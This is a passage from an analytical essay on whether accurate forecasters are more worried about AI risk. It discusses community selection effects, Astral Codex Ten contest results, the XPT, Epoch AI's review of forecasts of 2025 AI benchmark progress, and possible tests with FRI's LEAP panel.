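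Even taken at face value, the ranking doesn't fully fit the skill explanation, because Metaculus beat Samotsvety in the contest but gave a much lower estimate of AI risk. Contest results also partly reflect luck. Five of the 15 top scorers in 2022 entered again the next year, and they finished on average at the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners are at about the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest of their success to luck.

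The contests contained few questions about AI, so their results are little evidence of who forecasts it well. Metaculus's record on AI is uneven. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that their average log score on questions with numerical answers was 1.766, compared with 0.701 in the later AI Progress Tournament (higher is better). The earlier group may have been better at forecasting, or may have had easier questions. Forecasters in the later tournament who overestimated progress often did so by a wide margin, whereas XPT forecasters underestimated it.

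### How a shared community can connect accuracy with worry

Most entrants in Alexander's contests are his readers, many of whom are rationalists or effective altruists. The best-known winners come from the same circles. Wildeford was co-CEO of Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation, when he came 20th in 2022. Zach Stein-Perlman, an analyst at AI Impacts, came eighth. The winners added after the 2023 rescoring include Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs. The two people who helped Alexander run the 2022 contest worked on AI alignment research or teaching. Alexander lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the XPT's results.

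In a community like this, many of the well-known good forecasters will be worried about AI even if worry is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose 10 of a contest's top 30 entrants worry about AI, the same proportion as among all entrants. An observer from the community recognises six of those 10, because they work for organisations the observer follows, but only two of the other 20. Six of the eight forecasters the observer recognises are therefore worried about AI, compared with only a third of the top 30.

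The other winners in 2023 show how much such a list can leave out. The top five among entrants limited to five minutes per question included a doctoral student, a lawyer who had hardly forecast before and a trainee surgeon. Alexander knew almost nothing about the other two, one of whom never answered his emails. Nobody has reported what any of the five thought about AI, so the commenter's list couldn't include them even if they were as worried as Wildeford.

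Community membership can also distort the comparison between accurate and inaccurate forecasters, even with data on every entrant. Suppose a contest has 100 effective altruists, who on average put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, and 100 other people, who put it at 1%. Sixty of the effective altruists and 40 of the others score above the median for accuracy, perhaps because effective altruists practise forecasting more. Within each group, accurate and inaccurate people give the same estimates. The accurate half of the contest would still average 6.4% and the inaccurate half 4.6%. Comparing forecasters only within their own group would remove this difference.

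Astral Codex Ten reports that users of the rationalist site LessWrong did not significantly outperform the other entrants in the 2022 contest. This is weak evidence against the idea that rationalists forecast better in general, because the other entrants were mostly readers of the same blog and may have had similar habits. The published results also don't include anyone's estimate of AI risk, so they can't show whether the worried entrants did better.

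### Studies that measure accuracy and views on AI together

A fair test needs each person's accuracy record, their affiliation before they began forecasting together, and their estimate of AI risk. Some recent studies combine two of the three.

In the study that introduced FRI's LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless answers explained why the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. This result, from a different population, is consistent with the XPT's near-zero correlations, but it concerns how fast AI will advance rather than how dangerous it will be.

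The study closest to a direct test involved a group that was already worried about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts by 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows.

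| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
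| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and it underestimated revenue by almost half. If worry led people to exaggerate what AI can do, the group should have overestimated progress more consistently. The revenue error came partly from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' combined rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating from medium to high for its models' potential to help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which OpenAI then did. The group did overestimate public concern, as one might expect of people who talk mostly to others who share their worries.

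It is unfair to compare these forecasts with the XPT superforecasters', though they look far better. The survey's forecasters predicted one year ahead, after two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, while the XPT's predicted up to three years ahead from 2022. A group of sceptics answering the same survey might have done just as well.

Epoch AI compared respondents by how soon they expected AI to surpass human workers. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores and were slightly less accurate overall than those who expected it later, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Comparing respondents by how worried they were would be more relevant, and the survey data would allow it. About 100 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less, enough to compare with the other 300 or so.

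Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and Wildeford came 14th. Their results show that people prominent in AI forecasting can predict near-term progress well, but most of the people they beat were worried about AI too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to take a new edition of the survey. All of its questions are optional, so respondents can again skip the ones they find dull or difficult, but two years of answers from the same people would measure skill better than one year's answers do.

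FRI already has enough data for a rough version of the full test. It knows the XPT participants' accuracy, their estimates of AI risk and whether they had been to an effective altruism meetup. It could calculate the correlation between accuracy and estimates of AI risk separately for people who had and hadn't attended. If accurate people were more worried even among those who had never been to a meetup, community would be a less plausible explanation. The main obstacle is that only about 42 participants had attended. With so few people, a study would usually miss any correlation weaker than about 0.3. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five would take about 190 people in each group.

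LEAP is larger and could eventually provide a better test. FRI classified its experts by their ties to effective altruism, and the panel answers many questions that will resolve by 2030. FRI asked about risk in 2026, after saying in a reply to comments on *Introducing LEAP* that later surveys would do so. About 80 of the 280 experts recruited from its lists had ties to the movement. That is still a small group, but monthly surveys should measure each person's accuracy more precisely than 38 questions did. Even a clear result would not show whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the distant future. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that there is little good data on this.

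The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely.
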